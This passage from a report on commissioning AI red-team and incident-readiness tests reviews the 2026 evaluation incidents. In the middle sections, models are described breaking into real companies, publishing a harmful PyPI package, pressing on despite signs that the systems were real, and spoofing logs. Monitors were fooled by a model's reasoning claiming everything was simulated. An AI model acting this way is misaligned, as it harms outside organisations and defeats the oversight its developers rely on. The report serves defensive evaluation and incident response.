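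The company that supplies the model is harder to deal with. The retailer may control the agent's instructions and permissions, but the model often runs on the supplier's computers and serves many other customers. The supplier could mistake the test for misuse and suspend the retailer's account, which would stop the agent for everyone who uses it. Its terms may also restrict adversarial testing. The red-team provider therefore needs the supplier's written permission for the accounts, dates and methods involved, and a contact there who can reverse a suspension.

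If the supplier's whole support team knows about the test, however, the retailer can't find out how quickly that team would answer a real emergency call. Under the EU rules, a supplier's staff can belong to either the control team or the blue team, so one manager at the model company could know about the test while the support desk does not.

DORA also allows several financial firms to test a shared technology supplier together. Retailers that use the same model could do the same, which would spare the supplier dozens of separate tests. But they would need the supplier's cooperation, and a small retailer has little power to demand it.

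### How far the financial rules reach AI

A bank could include an AI agent in its next DORA test if the agent supports a critical function. The rules allow one of the chosen scenarios to involve a forward-looking and possibly fictional threat, so the bank could test what happens when an attacker takes over the agent without needing evidence that anyone had tried it.

These tests are less suited to failures without an attacker. The other scenarios must imitate identified attackers, and the rules describe each target in terms of the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of a system. If a bank's agent misread a rule and waived fees for thousands of customers, the error might leave all four intact. A bank that wanted to rehearse such a failure would probably have to arrange a separate test.

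CBEST's latest findings treat AI mainly as something that increases firms' exposure and helps attackers, for example by making phishing easier. They don't report how any firm noticed or stopped a failure of its own AI system.

Outside testers have begun to examine how people and software oversee AI agents at the companies that develop them. METR reported in October 2026 that an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

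## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection

Outside providers can also cause real incidents. During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real organisations' computer systems while taking tests built by Irregular, a specialist AI testing firm. Nobody planned these incidents as readiness tests, but the people who should have noticed them had no warning, as in a live test. The dates of the intrusions and their discovery therefore show how long some organisations took to detect harm from an AI agent, which none of the published live tests measured.

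Irregular's tests were meant to measure a new model's hacking ability before its release. The model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do, so safety depends on keeping the model away from real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection.

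That account, published on 30 July, described three incidents. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and instead got into a real company with the same name, where it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

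Anthropic found these six by reviewing 141,006 runs. In August, staff who were assembling transcripts for an outside review found a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Anthropic disclosed this run as a fourth incident in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding no others as serious.

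### How long everyone took

The delays in the table are calculated from Anthropic's dates and, for the last row, from the date OpenAI (2026) says Irregular contacted it. Some delays are ranges because Anthropic gives only the month.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| January: earliest known incident | August: Anthropic finds it | 6 to 8 months |
| April: earliest of the other three incidents | 24 July: Anthropic has identified all three | 85 to 114 days |
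| 21 July: OpenAI discloses a separate break-in by its own models | 23 July: Anthropic starts its review | 2 days |
| 23 July: review starts | 24 July: Anthropic has identified all three | 1 day |
| 24 July: all three identified | 27 July: Anthropic notifies Irregular and the victims | 3 days |
| 27 July: Irregular hears from Anthropic | 29 July: OpenAI hears from Irregular | 2 days |

Anthropic took only a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to 114 days. It started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure, and its own routine might not have led it to do so. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

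Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would still have been more likely than not to miss them all.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July, before it had confirmed what had happened. This contained the problem on the day Anthropic detected it, but only in its own runs. Irregular didn't hear about the problem until the following Monday, and OpenAI didn't hear until the Wednesday, so another developer using the same environment that weekend would have had no reason to stop. The victims couldn't replace stolen passwords or close the weaknesses the models had used until somebody told them. A provisional warning to Irregular on the Thursday would have done little harm, even if it had turned out to be wrong.

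Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. The fastest response came from PyPI, whose security systems automatically removed the harmful package in less than an hour, according to Anthropic's corrected figure. This limited the damage, although 15 systems had already run the package and the model had obtained the security company's credentials. The removal does not seem to have led anyone back to the test, so in the terms used for scoring, PyPI contained its part of the incident but nobody detected the whole.

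### Six runs among 141,006

Irregular's August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, argues that such events are hard to spot in logs. A model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security tools raise alerts about almost everything it does. The harmful behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

A simple calculation supports Irregular's point. Suppose a monitor catches all six harmful runs and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

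**False alarms = 1% × (141,006 − 6) = 1,410**

A reviewer would have to read 1,416 alerts, six of which would be real. At ten minutes each, that is about six weeks of full-time work. After the first few hundred false alarms, the reviewer might well start closing alerts as quickly as the retailer's analyst closed the one at 9:40.

The problem gets much worse if the monitor is applied to individual actions. If each action independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a harmless run of 300 actions has a 95% chance of raising at least one. A human would then need to review almost every run.

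Anthropic faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in its September search. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, just under 2%. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 70 years of working time, so Anthropic had Claude read them.

Using a model to read transcripts creates another weakness. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In the research model's transcript, by contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't described the harm in its reasoning. A provider that relies on this kind of monitor should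 run it both with and without the reasoning.

Context can also cause errors in a tool that blocks actions as they happen. Anthropic tested the blocking tool from its coding product, Claude Code, and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the tool had instructions not to interrupt.

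None of this explains why nobody noticed the internet connection itself. No traffic should leave an environment that is supposed to be sealed, so a rule can raise an alarm at any connection to an outside address. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model's behaviour is suspicious, and it should produce very few false alarms. It could have fired the first time a model reached the internet. Anthropic lists checking every internet route before a test, real-time monitoring and closer reading of network logs among the controls that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Irregular's argument about a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack" applies much better to tests where the model is allowed to use the internet.

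### The accounts compared

Four companies have described what happened, in very different amounts of detail. Meta's account is the thinnest. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports Meta's confirmation that its model Muse Spark 1.1 got internet access through its evaluator's error and exploited a weakness at another company. A further report that the model changed things inside that company remains unconfirmed. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

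| Account | What it discloses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to September | Four incidents, seven runs, the models involved, when it found them and how | The victims' names and the exact dates of the break-ins |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A model got into a real website that shared its fictional target's name | When this happened and in how many runs |
| Meta, 5 August | A model breached one company | Almost everything else |
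| Irregular, August | How the name clash arose, and roughly how rare the incidents were | How many incidents and victims there were, and when |

The accounts conflict over how many tests went wrong. Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and treats the later disclosures as the same issue. Anthropic reported in July that each of its three incidents came from a different scenario, and only one involved the name clash that Irregular describes at length. Irregular might mean that one configuration error affected several scenarios, which would fit both accounts, but it doesn't say so in its post.

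In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also finds three different explanations for the name clash in Irregular's post. Irregular attributes the clash to human oversight, says the real domain was not widely known, and recommends repeated checks because new domains keep appearing. These explanations call for different remedies. Rechecking names before each run would help if somebody registered the domain after Irregular wrote the test, but not if a careless check had missed an existing domain.

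Woodward's most useful criticism is that the post gives no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no way for outsiders to confirm that Irregular has made them. The report listing the gaps found in a tabletop exercise should include all three, and so should a provider's own post-mortem. The Record's complaint that Irregular did not say whether the affected third parties had been told seems to be mistaken. The post says they had been, though it gives no dates.

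Irregular says that developers usually want results in 48 to 72 hours, and that it runs thousands of simulations on at least two models in that time. Any careful check of every network route and every invented company name has to fit into the same two or three days. Irregular doesn't blame the deadline, but a client that sets such a short one shares responsibility for what the provider leaves out.

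Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, because real attackers use the internet. That is a good reason to allow access in some tests, but it doesn't excuse the access in these, which Irregular says was unintentional. According to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them. This will make the tests safer but probably less realistic.

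Limited internet access can also make a test's results misleading. ComplexDiscovery describes a test in which another provider, Frontier Security, blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable for software updates. The Chinese model Kimi K3 used that access to download the answers to its test. No outside organisation was harmed, but a client would have received a score for hacking skill that the model had not shown.

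Anthropic's explanation has changed too. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

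Anthropic also found the research model's decision to stop less reassuring because, when it replayed the model from that moment, the model stopped again in only about 5% of attempts. A client therefore shouldn't count on an agent to contain an incident it has caused, even if it has done so once.

Publishing quickly was still right, because the victims and Irregular's other clients needed to know. But a first notice should separate facts established from the logs, such as which systems an agent reached and when, from theories about why it did so.

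By September, METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and permission for its employees to share confidential information. Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Neither a METR report nor the white paper appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Other incidents that summer

Two other incidents from the same month involved different failures and were detected faster. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape a restricted environment that OpenAI ran itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, but the agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

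| Incident | Start | Detection | Containment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Claude, first three incidents | April | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July | Irregular and the victims on 27 July |
| Irregular's tests of Claude, fourth incident | January | August, by Anthropic | Irregular had fixed the environment by 30 July | Affected parties by September |
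| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Before 16 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Before OpenAI made contact | Hugging Face went public on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July |
| UK AISI's cyber tests | 25 July | 28 July, by UK AISI | About an hour after detection | OpenAI on 3 August, the public on 4 August |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have caught the activity itself. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that Hugging Face's team had stopped the agents and begun reconstructing the attack before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI, which was running the test, seems to have learned that its own agents were responsible several days after Hugging Face reported the attack, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*.

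Hugging Face's detection may also have helped to expose the Irregular incidents. Its report came five days before OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review. That review led Anthropic to call Irregular, and Irregular to call OpenAI. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as Anthropic's victims, the other incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

UK AISI had the best-documented response. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the tests began. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI then declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the environments. Information Security Buzz reports that it also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. The team detected the agents' activity from network traffic even though the agents were allowed to use the internet, which weakens the argument that such activity is nearly impossible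 to distinguish from a legitimate test.

Notification was slower. OpenAI learned of an incident involving one of its models six days after UK AISI had contained it. UK AISI could have warned OpenAI sooner that one of OpenAI's models might be involved, even if it needed those six days to work out which model had done what.

### Why the cases can't give a failure rate

The times in the table come from real incidents, so a provider can use them to make a scenario believable. If a client thinks it far-fetched that an incident could go undetected for months, the provider can point to the Anthropic case. But the cases don't show how often agents behave this way, because the rate depends heavily on the test.

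Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. At UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. For Mythos 5 alone, the figure was nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In Anthropic's later simulations, where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour and the task had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs.

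These figures are compatible because the 141,006 runs include many in which a model had no reason to look outside its environment, while UK AISI used two hard challenges with internet access. None of them applies to the retailer's refund agent, which has its normal safeguards and no instruction to break into anything. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but in its own tests, models also tried to get out of restricted environments during routine software work. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of those runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

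The cases are also limited to incidents that somebody looked for. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them. A company without such records would find nothing and might believe that nothing had happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident, and that finding out can be expensive. A law that requires prompt notice therefore does little about an incident like the one in January unless the company is also required to look for incidents.

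### What to ask a provider

The retailer's tests would involve much weaker models and less risky tasks than Irregular's, but its provider could still harm outsiders. For example, the provider might copy the refund agent to its own servers and invent a courier company for the test. If the courier's name matches a real firm's web address, and outgoing email works, the agent could send customers' details to that firm.

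A client should therefore ask what the agent can reach during a test and when somebody last checked. A log of failed attempts to reach outside addresses, made on the morning of the test, is much better evidence than a diagram from the day the provider built the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, block the internet by default and keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. They should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and with no internet connection. For the refund agent, the provider should check the name of every invented courier, bank and customer at the same time, because a domain that was free in March may belong to someone by May.

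The agent's instructions also matter. Anthropic wants testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access", which may be false. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. The agent also needs a way to give up. In the January incident, the model attacked real targets after failing to abort its task. If the retailer's test order database goes down, the agent should be able to stop and tell a person.

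Clients that share a provider also need protection from each other. During UK AISI's tests, an OpenAI model used an access token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. A retailer should ask whether its test data, passwords and agent share any machine or account with another client's.

Logs need to be protected from the agent and kept long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in that case were spoofed, so a provider should keep network records where the agent can't reach them. A provider that deleted its logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence of the January incident months before anyone looked for it. ComplexDiscovery advises organisations to settle in advance who owns the logs, who monitors them and how long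 to keep them. The contract should also name a person who will review the network records of every run within a few days, because unread logs were the main problem at both Anthropic and Irregular.

The provider's duties after an incident need the most attention, because clients have little leverage once something has gone wrong. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether clients beyond the three known developers were affected. A client that had heard nothing could not tell whether it was unaffected or hadn't been told. The retailer's contract should require a call within hours of any suspected fault in a shared environment, even if the fault was found in somebody else's test, and written confirmation if the retailer is unaffected. It should also state who warns the victims, who pays them and who tells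 regulators. ComplexDiscovery notes that there is no public information on how Irregular's contracts divided these responsibilities.

The retailer can test some of the answers. If one senior person at the provider agrees, the retailer could put a link to a harmless web page of its own in the test data and see whether the agent opens it. A visit to the page would show that the environment isn't sealed, and the retailer could then time how long the provider takes to call.

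## Does testing make organisations better prepared?

A test can reveal that nobody reads the refund ledger, but the retailer is better prepared only if somebody then starts reading it. Testers give the best account of why that may not happen. For *Organization Matters*, researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. They recruited the first participants through platforms such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest colleagues. The researchers used two early interviews to refine their questions, and the 15 that followed averaged 46 minutes. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and only two worked for outsourcing firms.

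Eleven interviewees said testing began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a basic design flaw that late is expensive and delays the launch. One of the two outsourced testers said his team got into weather-prediction software through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Managers at first enjoyed the team's fake disaster warnings and considered using them for publicity, but they ordered the attacks to stop when it became clear that the defenders couldn't fix the weakness. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The other outsourced tester said his own boss hinted, on the fifth day of a test, that the team should let the defenders win.

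Two people are too few to show how common such pressure is, but their jobs are the most similar in the study to those of a commercial provider's staff. Testers' lower rank probably adds to the pressure. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

Regulation also narrowed what people tested. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Such keyword lists reflect Chinese rules, but organisations anywhere could start testing only what a regulator checks. Those checks are unlikely to cover a refund agent that misreads the thirty-day rule.

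The interviews are mostly about system tests, and nobody measured whether the organisations handled later incidents any better. The interviews do suggest that a client can pay for a competent test and still fix very little.

### Would a different kind of test help?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public cases of AI red teaming, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and surveyed the research literature. They found vague aims and no common standard for reporting, and only half of the cases had published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater".

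Buyers now have more guidance, including OWASP's criteria for choosing a provider, Japan AISI's guide and AIUC-1. Disclosure has improved less; ElevenLabs' announcement, for example, left out the failure rate. Companies wrote the fullest public accounts of 2026 to explain incidents, and might not have written them otherwise.

In 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argued that testers concentrate on the model's flaws and neglect the system around it. The paper proposes adding a broader review at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, the retailer's reviewers would ask whether the company needed an AI agent to handle refunds. At the design stage, they would ask how anyone would notice the agent's mistakes.

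Replit's shared database, the internet connection in Irregular's tests and the retailer's refund queue all support the complaint, because testers who looked only at a model's answers would have missed them. But the paper doesn't compare organisations that adopted the broader approach with those that didn't. A provider with five days also can't examine seven stages properly, and might spend the week interviewing managers instead of trying to extract a refund.

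Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. They point out that security testers already have formal rules of engagement and established ways to report a weakness to whoever can fix it. They also accept that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and recommend adding layers of protection around the model.

A cybersecurity red team imitates an attacker, but most of the cases of actual harm that Wang and colleagues examined involved no attacker. Sinha and colleagues do discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and compare them to insider threats. In 2025 they thought such systems posed very little risk. That judgement now looks out of date, but the comparison with insiders has become more useful.

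Joining the older field of cybersecurity would give AI testers better procedures. But cybersecurity has had trouble showing that its own exercises improve later performance, so AI testers would still not know whether theirs do.

### What phishing experiments found

No controlled study appears to have examined whether readiness tests for AI incidents make organisations better at handling later incidents. The closest large experiments involve simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake malicious emails and records who clicks and who reports the message. Anyone who clicks usually sees a short lesson, which serves as the debriefing after a small live test.

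In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked saw a different kind of lesson in each of four groups, and only an error page in the fifth. On average, the share of emails clicked was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the fifth.

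The effect was small partly because few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to click than those who had seen one but not finished it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although finishing a page of plain advice brought no similar benefit.

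Two other large experiments also had discouraging results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons after a click did not make staff more resilient, and may have made them more vulnerable. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm with one fake email, sent after any training. Neither lectures nor lectures with interactive exercises had a significant effect on clicks or reports. Most staff had to take the annual course, so the untrained group was small and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

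Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Across 20 subsidiaries of a European company, with more than 1,300 employees, the success rate of fake emails halved within six months. Staff who clicked had to finish a lesson before returning to work, which might be more effective than showing them a page they can close. But everyone took part in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Success rates also varied widely between emails, from 36% for the most successful to zero for two of them. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, still describe the value of such training as "hotly-debated".

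An employer can easily misjudge training from its own records. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 fake-email campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email were shown a lesson, yet they clicked on the next email 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Hydari and colleagues attribute most repeat clicking to the kind of people who click, so this gap overstates any harm from the lesson. After adjusting for lasting differences between people and for their earlier behaviour, they estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

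Comparing companies that buy readiness tests with companies that don't would have the same problem. The buyers might be unusually careful, or might have just had a serious incident.

### How far the phishing results apply

The phishing results apply most directly when the provider's main recommendation is to train support staff to spot forged receipts, because clicking on a link is also a decision one person makes in seconds. Many of the repairs that follow a readiness test don't depend on such decisions, so the phishing results don't show that the tests are useless. The retailer can give the on-call engineer authority to stop the agent, or make the stop button cancel queued refunds, without teaching anyone to be more alert.

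UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers would prefer employers to invest in two-factor authentication and in password managers that work only on the correct website. The retailer's equivalent of these safeguards would be the payout cap.

Training also changes knowledge more reliably than behaviour. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*. Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour improved by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour itself was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. Staff who feel much better informed after a tabletop exercise may still respond to alerts as they did before.

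The results on reporting are more relevant to detection, because an organisation needs only one person to report an attack. Lain and colleagues found that reports from employees allowed the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable workload. In the study by Rozema and Davis, for 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked. Training did not significantly change this share.

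Simple arithmetic helps to explain how an organisation can do well when most of its members don't. Employees in the study by Hydari and colleagues reported 5.6% of the fake emails. If 50 people receive the same message and each independently has that chance of reporting it, then:

**Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁵⁰ ≈ 94%**

Only one analyst saw the retailer's 9:40 alert. Sending such alerts to a few more people, including somebody in payments, might help more than retraining that analyst. But more people would also receive the false alarms, and each may leave an alert to somebody else if they know others have seen it.

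### What emergency exercises found

Hospital emergency exercises are closer to readiness tests because they involve teams, written plans and questions of authority, but the studies are much smaller. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues, 2022) reports on four Swiss hospital pharmacies that went through two simulated disasters, four to fourteen months apart. Staff learned of each exercise only minutes before it began. They carried out 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the average time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5.

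The 23-minute figure understates the improvement because the average excludes one pharmacy that never assembled a team in the first exercise. Average detection times similarly exclude incidents that nobody detected.

Three of the four pharmacies had no disaster plan at first and wrote one before the second exercise, and all three then assembled their teams much faster. The fourth, which already had a plan, took five minutes both times. This suggests that having a plan speeds up the start of a response. But the fourth pharmacy's share of expected actions rose by 14 points, about as much as the others' 13 to 17, so writing a first plan can't fully explain the improvement. Practice and the fourth pharmacy's improvements to its plan may have helped.

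The second scenario may also have been easier. Every pharmacy responded to a simulated road accident first and a simulated terrorist attack second, so none attempted the attack scenario without earlier practice. The assessors included each hospital's chief pharmacist, who knew which exercise came first and may have expected to see improvement in the second.

In March 2017, health services in Manchester held a tabletop exercise and a live simulation to test a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) draws on 86 survey responses from health staff, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviews with 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not.

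Skryabina and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call a survey of how people felt "strong" and "objective". The tabletop exercise was mainly for commanders, who may have felt better prepared anyway. The interviews are more persuasive, because staff described following the plan they had recently practised and supporting colleagues who had missed the exercises. That support also makes it harder to compare people who attended with those who didn't, since both may have benefited. A trial of readiness tests should therefore compare whole organisations instead of individuals within one.

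Reviews of this research do not settle whether exercises make organisations better prepared. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 relevant studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Their review was about exercise design, so it gives no average effect, but they describe the effect on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and calls exercises an "excellent tool", but recommends evaluating them more rigorously.

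Even good results from hospitals would apply to only part of the retailer's problem. Emergency exercises are better evidence of how teams respond to an incident they have recognised than of whether they will recognise one. A pharmacy asked to supply fifty casualties knows that something has happened, whereas the retailer's staff had to work out that a sales promotion had not caused the rise in refunds.

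### When a retest finds less

Suppose the retailer's first readiness test produces twelve findings and a retest six months later produces four. The drop has at least three possible explanations, though the provider will probably present it as progress.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Stopping the agent now also cancels queued refunds | The weakness stays fixed in a scenario that looks quite different |
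| Familiarity | Staff recognise the forged receipts from last time | The improvement disappears in an unfamiliar scenario |
| Easier test | The second set of forgeries is cruder | Retailers that have never had a test also do well on it |

Sending an easier test email can reduce clicks much more than training does. At UC San Diego Health, 30.8% of recipients clicked on an email about holiday policy, but 1.8% clicked on one about an Outlook password. That difference of 29 points is 17 times the effect of the training. An employer that sent the first email in January and the second in June could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything.

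A provider could unintentionally make a retest easier, for example by reusing old attacks to save time. It could also do so under the sort of pressure the two outsourced testers described.

Familiarity has some value, because staff who have phoned the finance director once will probably do it faster the next time. But the retailer may wrongly believe it is ready for incidents in general when its staff have only become good at spotting one kind of forged receipt.

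### A study that could separate the explanations

Testing similar organisations in a random order would distinguish between these explanations much better than a single client's retest. Imagine a trial with 80 retailers that use refund agents, randomly divided into four groups of 20:

1. Independent writers prepare a bank of scenarios, half with an attacker and half without. The provider that runs the readiness tests never sees them.
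2. At the start, and every three months for nine months, all 80 retailers face two unannounced scenarios from the bank. Everyone gets the same two in the same fortnight.
3. After the first round, one group has a full readiness test, receives the report and makes repairs before the next round. The second and third groups do the same after the next two rounds.
4. Assessors who don't know which retailers have had the readiness test score the responses.
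5. The fourth group has its test after the final round, so no retailer misses out.

In each of the last three rounds, the main result would be:

**Effect = share of scenarios detected by tested retailers − share detected by retailers still waiting**

An easy scenario or a better AI model released halfway through the year would help both groups equally. The trial could also compare the harm done before containment and the number of false alarms.

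To separate repair from familiarity, the trial would need different kinds of scenario. One scenario in each round could involve a weakness from the readiness test in an unfamiliar form, such as an agent whose gift vouchers stay in a queue after somebody stops it. The other could involve a weakness the test didn't cover. The last round could also include a near-copy of the original forged receipts. If tested retailers did better only on the near-copy, familiarity would be the likely cause. If they also did better on the vouchers, they had probably repaired the weakness or learned something that carried over, and engineers could tell these apart by checking whether the stop button now cancels the queue. Doing better on the unrelated scenarios would be the best evidence of better general preparedness.

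The trial has to be large because each retailer provides so few results. Suppose readiness testing raises the share of scenarios detected from 50% (*p*₁) to 70% (*p*₂). For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the usual formula for the number of results needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

This gives about 90. Results from the same retailer tend to be similar, so with six results per retailer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed doubles to about 180. The trial would produce 240 results from tested retailers and 240 from those still waiting, which leaves some room for dropouts and for the unequal groups in two of the rounds. Detecting an improvement of only ten points would take more than four times as many results.

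Measuring the retailers would also give them practice. Those still waiting would face several unannounced scenarios and might improve as a result, so the trial would probably underestimate the benefit of testing. Withholding feedback until the end would reduce this problem, but the researchers would have to tell a retailer immediately if its stop button didn't work.

At £1,600 a day, two testers working five days at each retailer would cost £1.28 million in total, excluding the cost of the scenarios that measure the outcome. The most plausible sponsor is an insurer or certifier with many similar clients. It can't test them all in the same month, so it could easily choose the order at random. UC San Diego Health similarly ran its trial as part of training that its staff already had to take. An insurer could also track claims after the trial to see whether retailers that did better on the scenarios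 later lost less money in real incidents.
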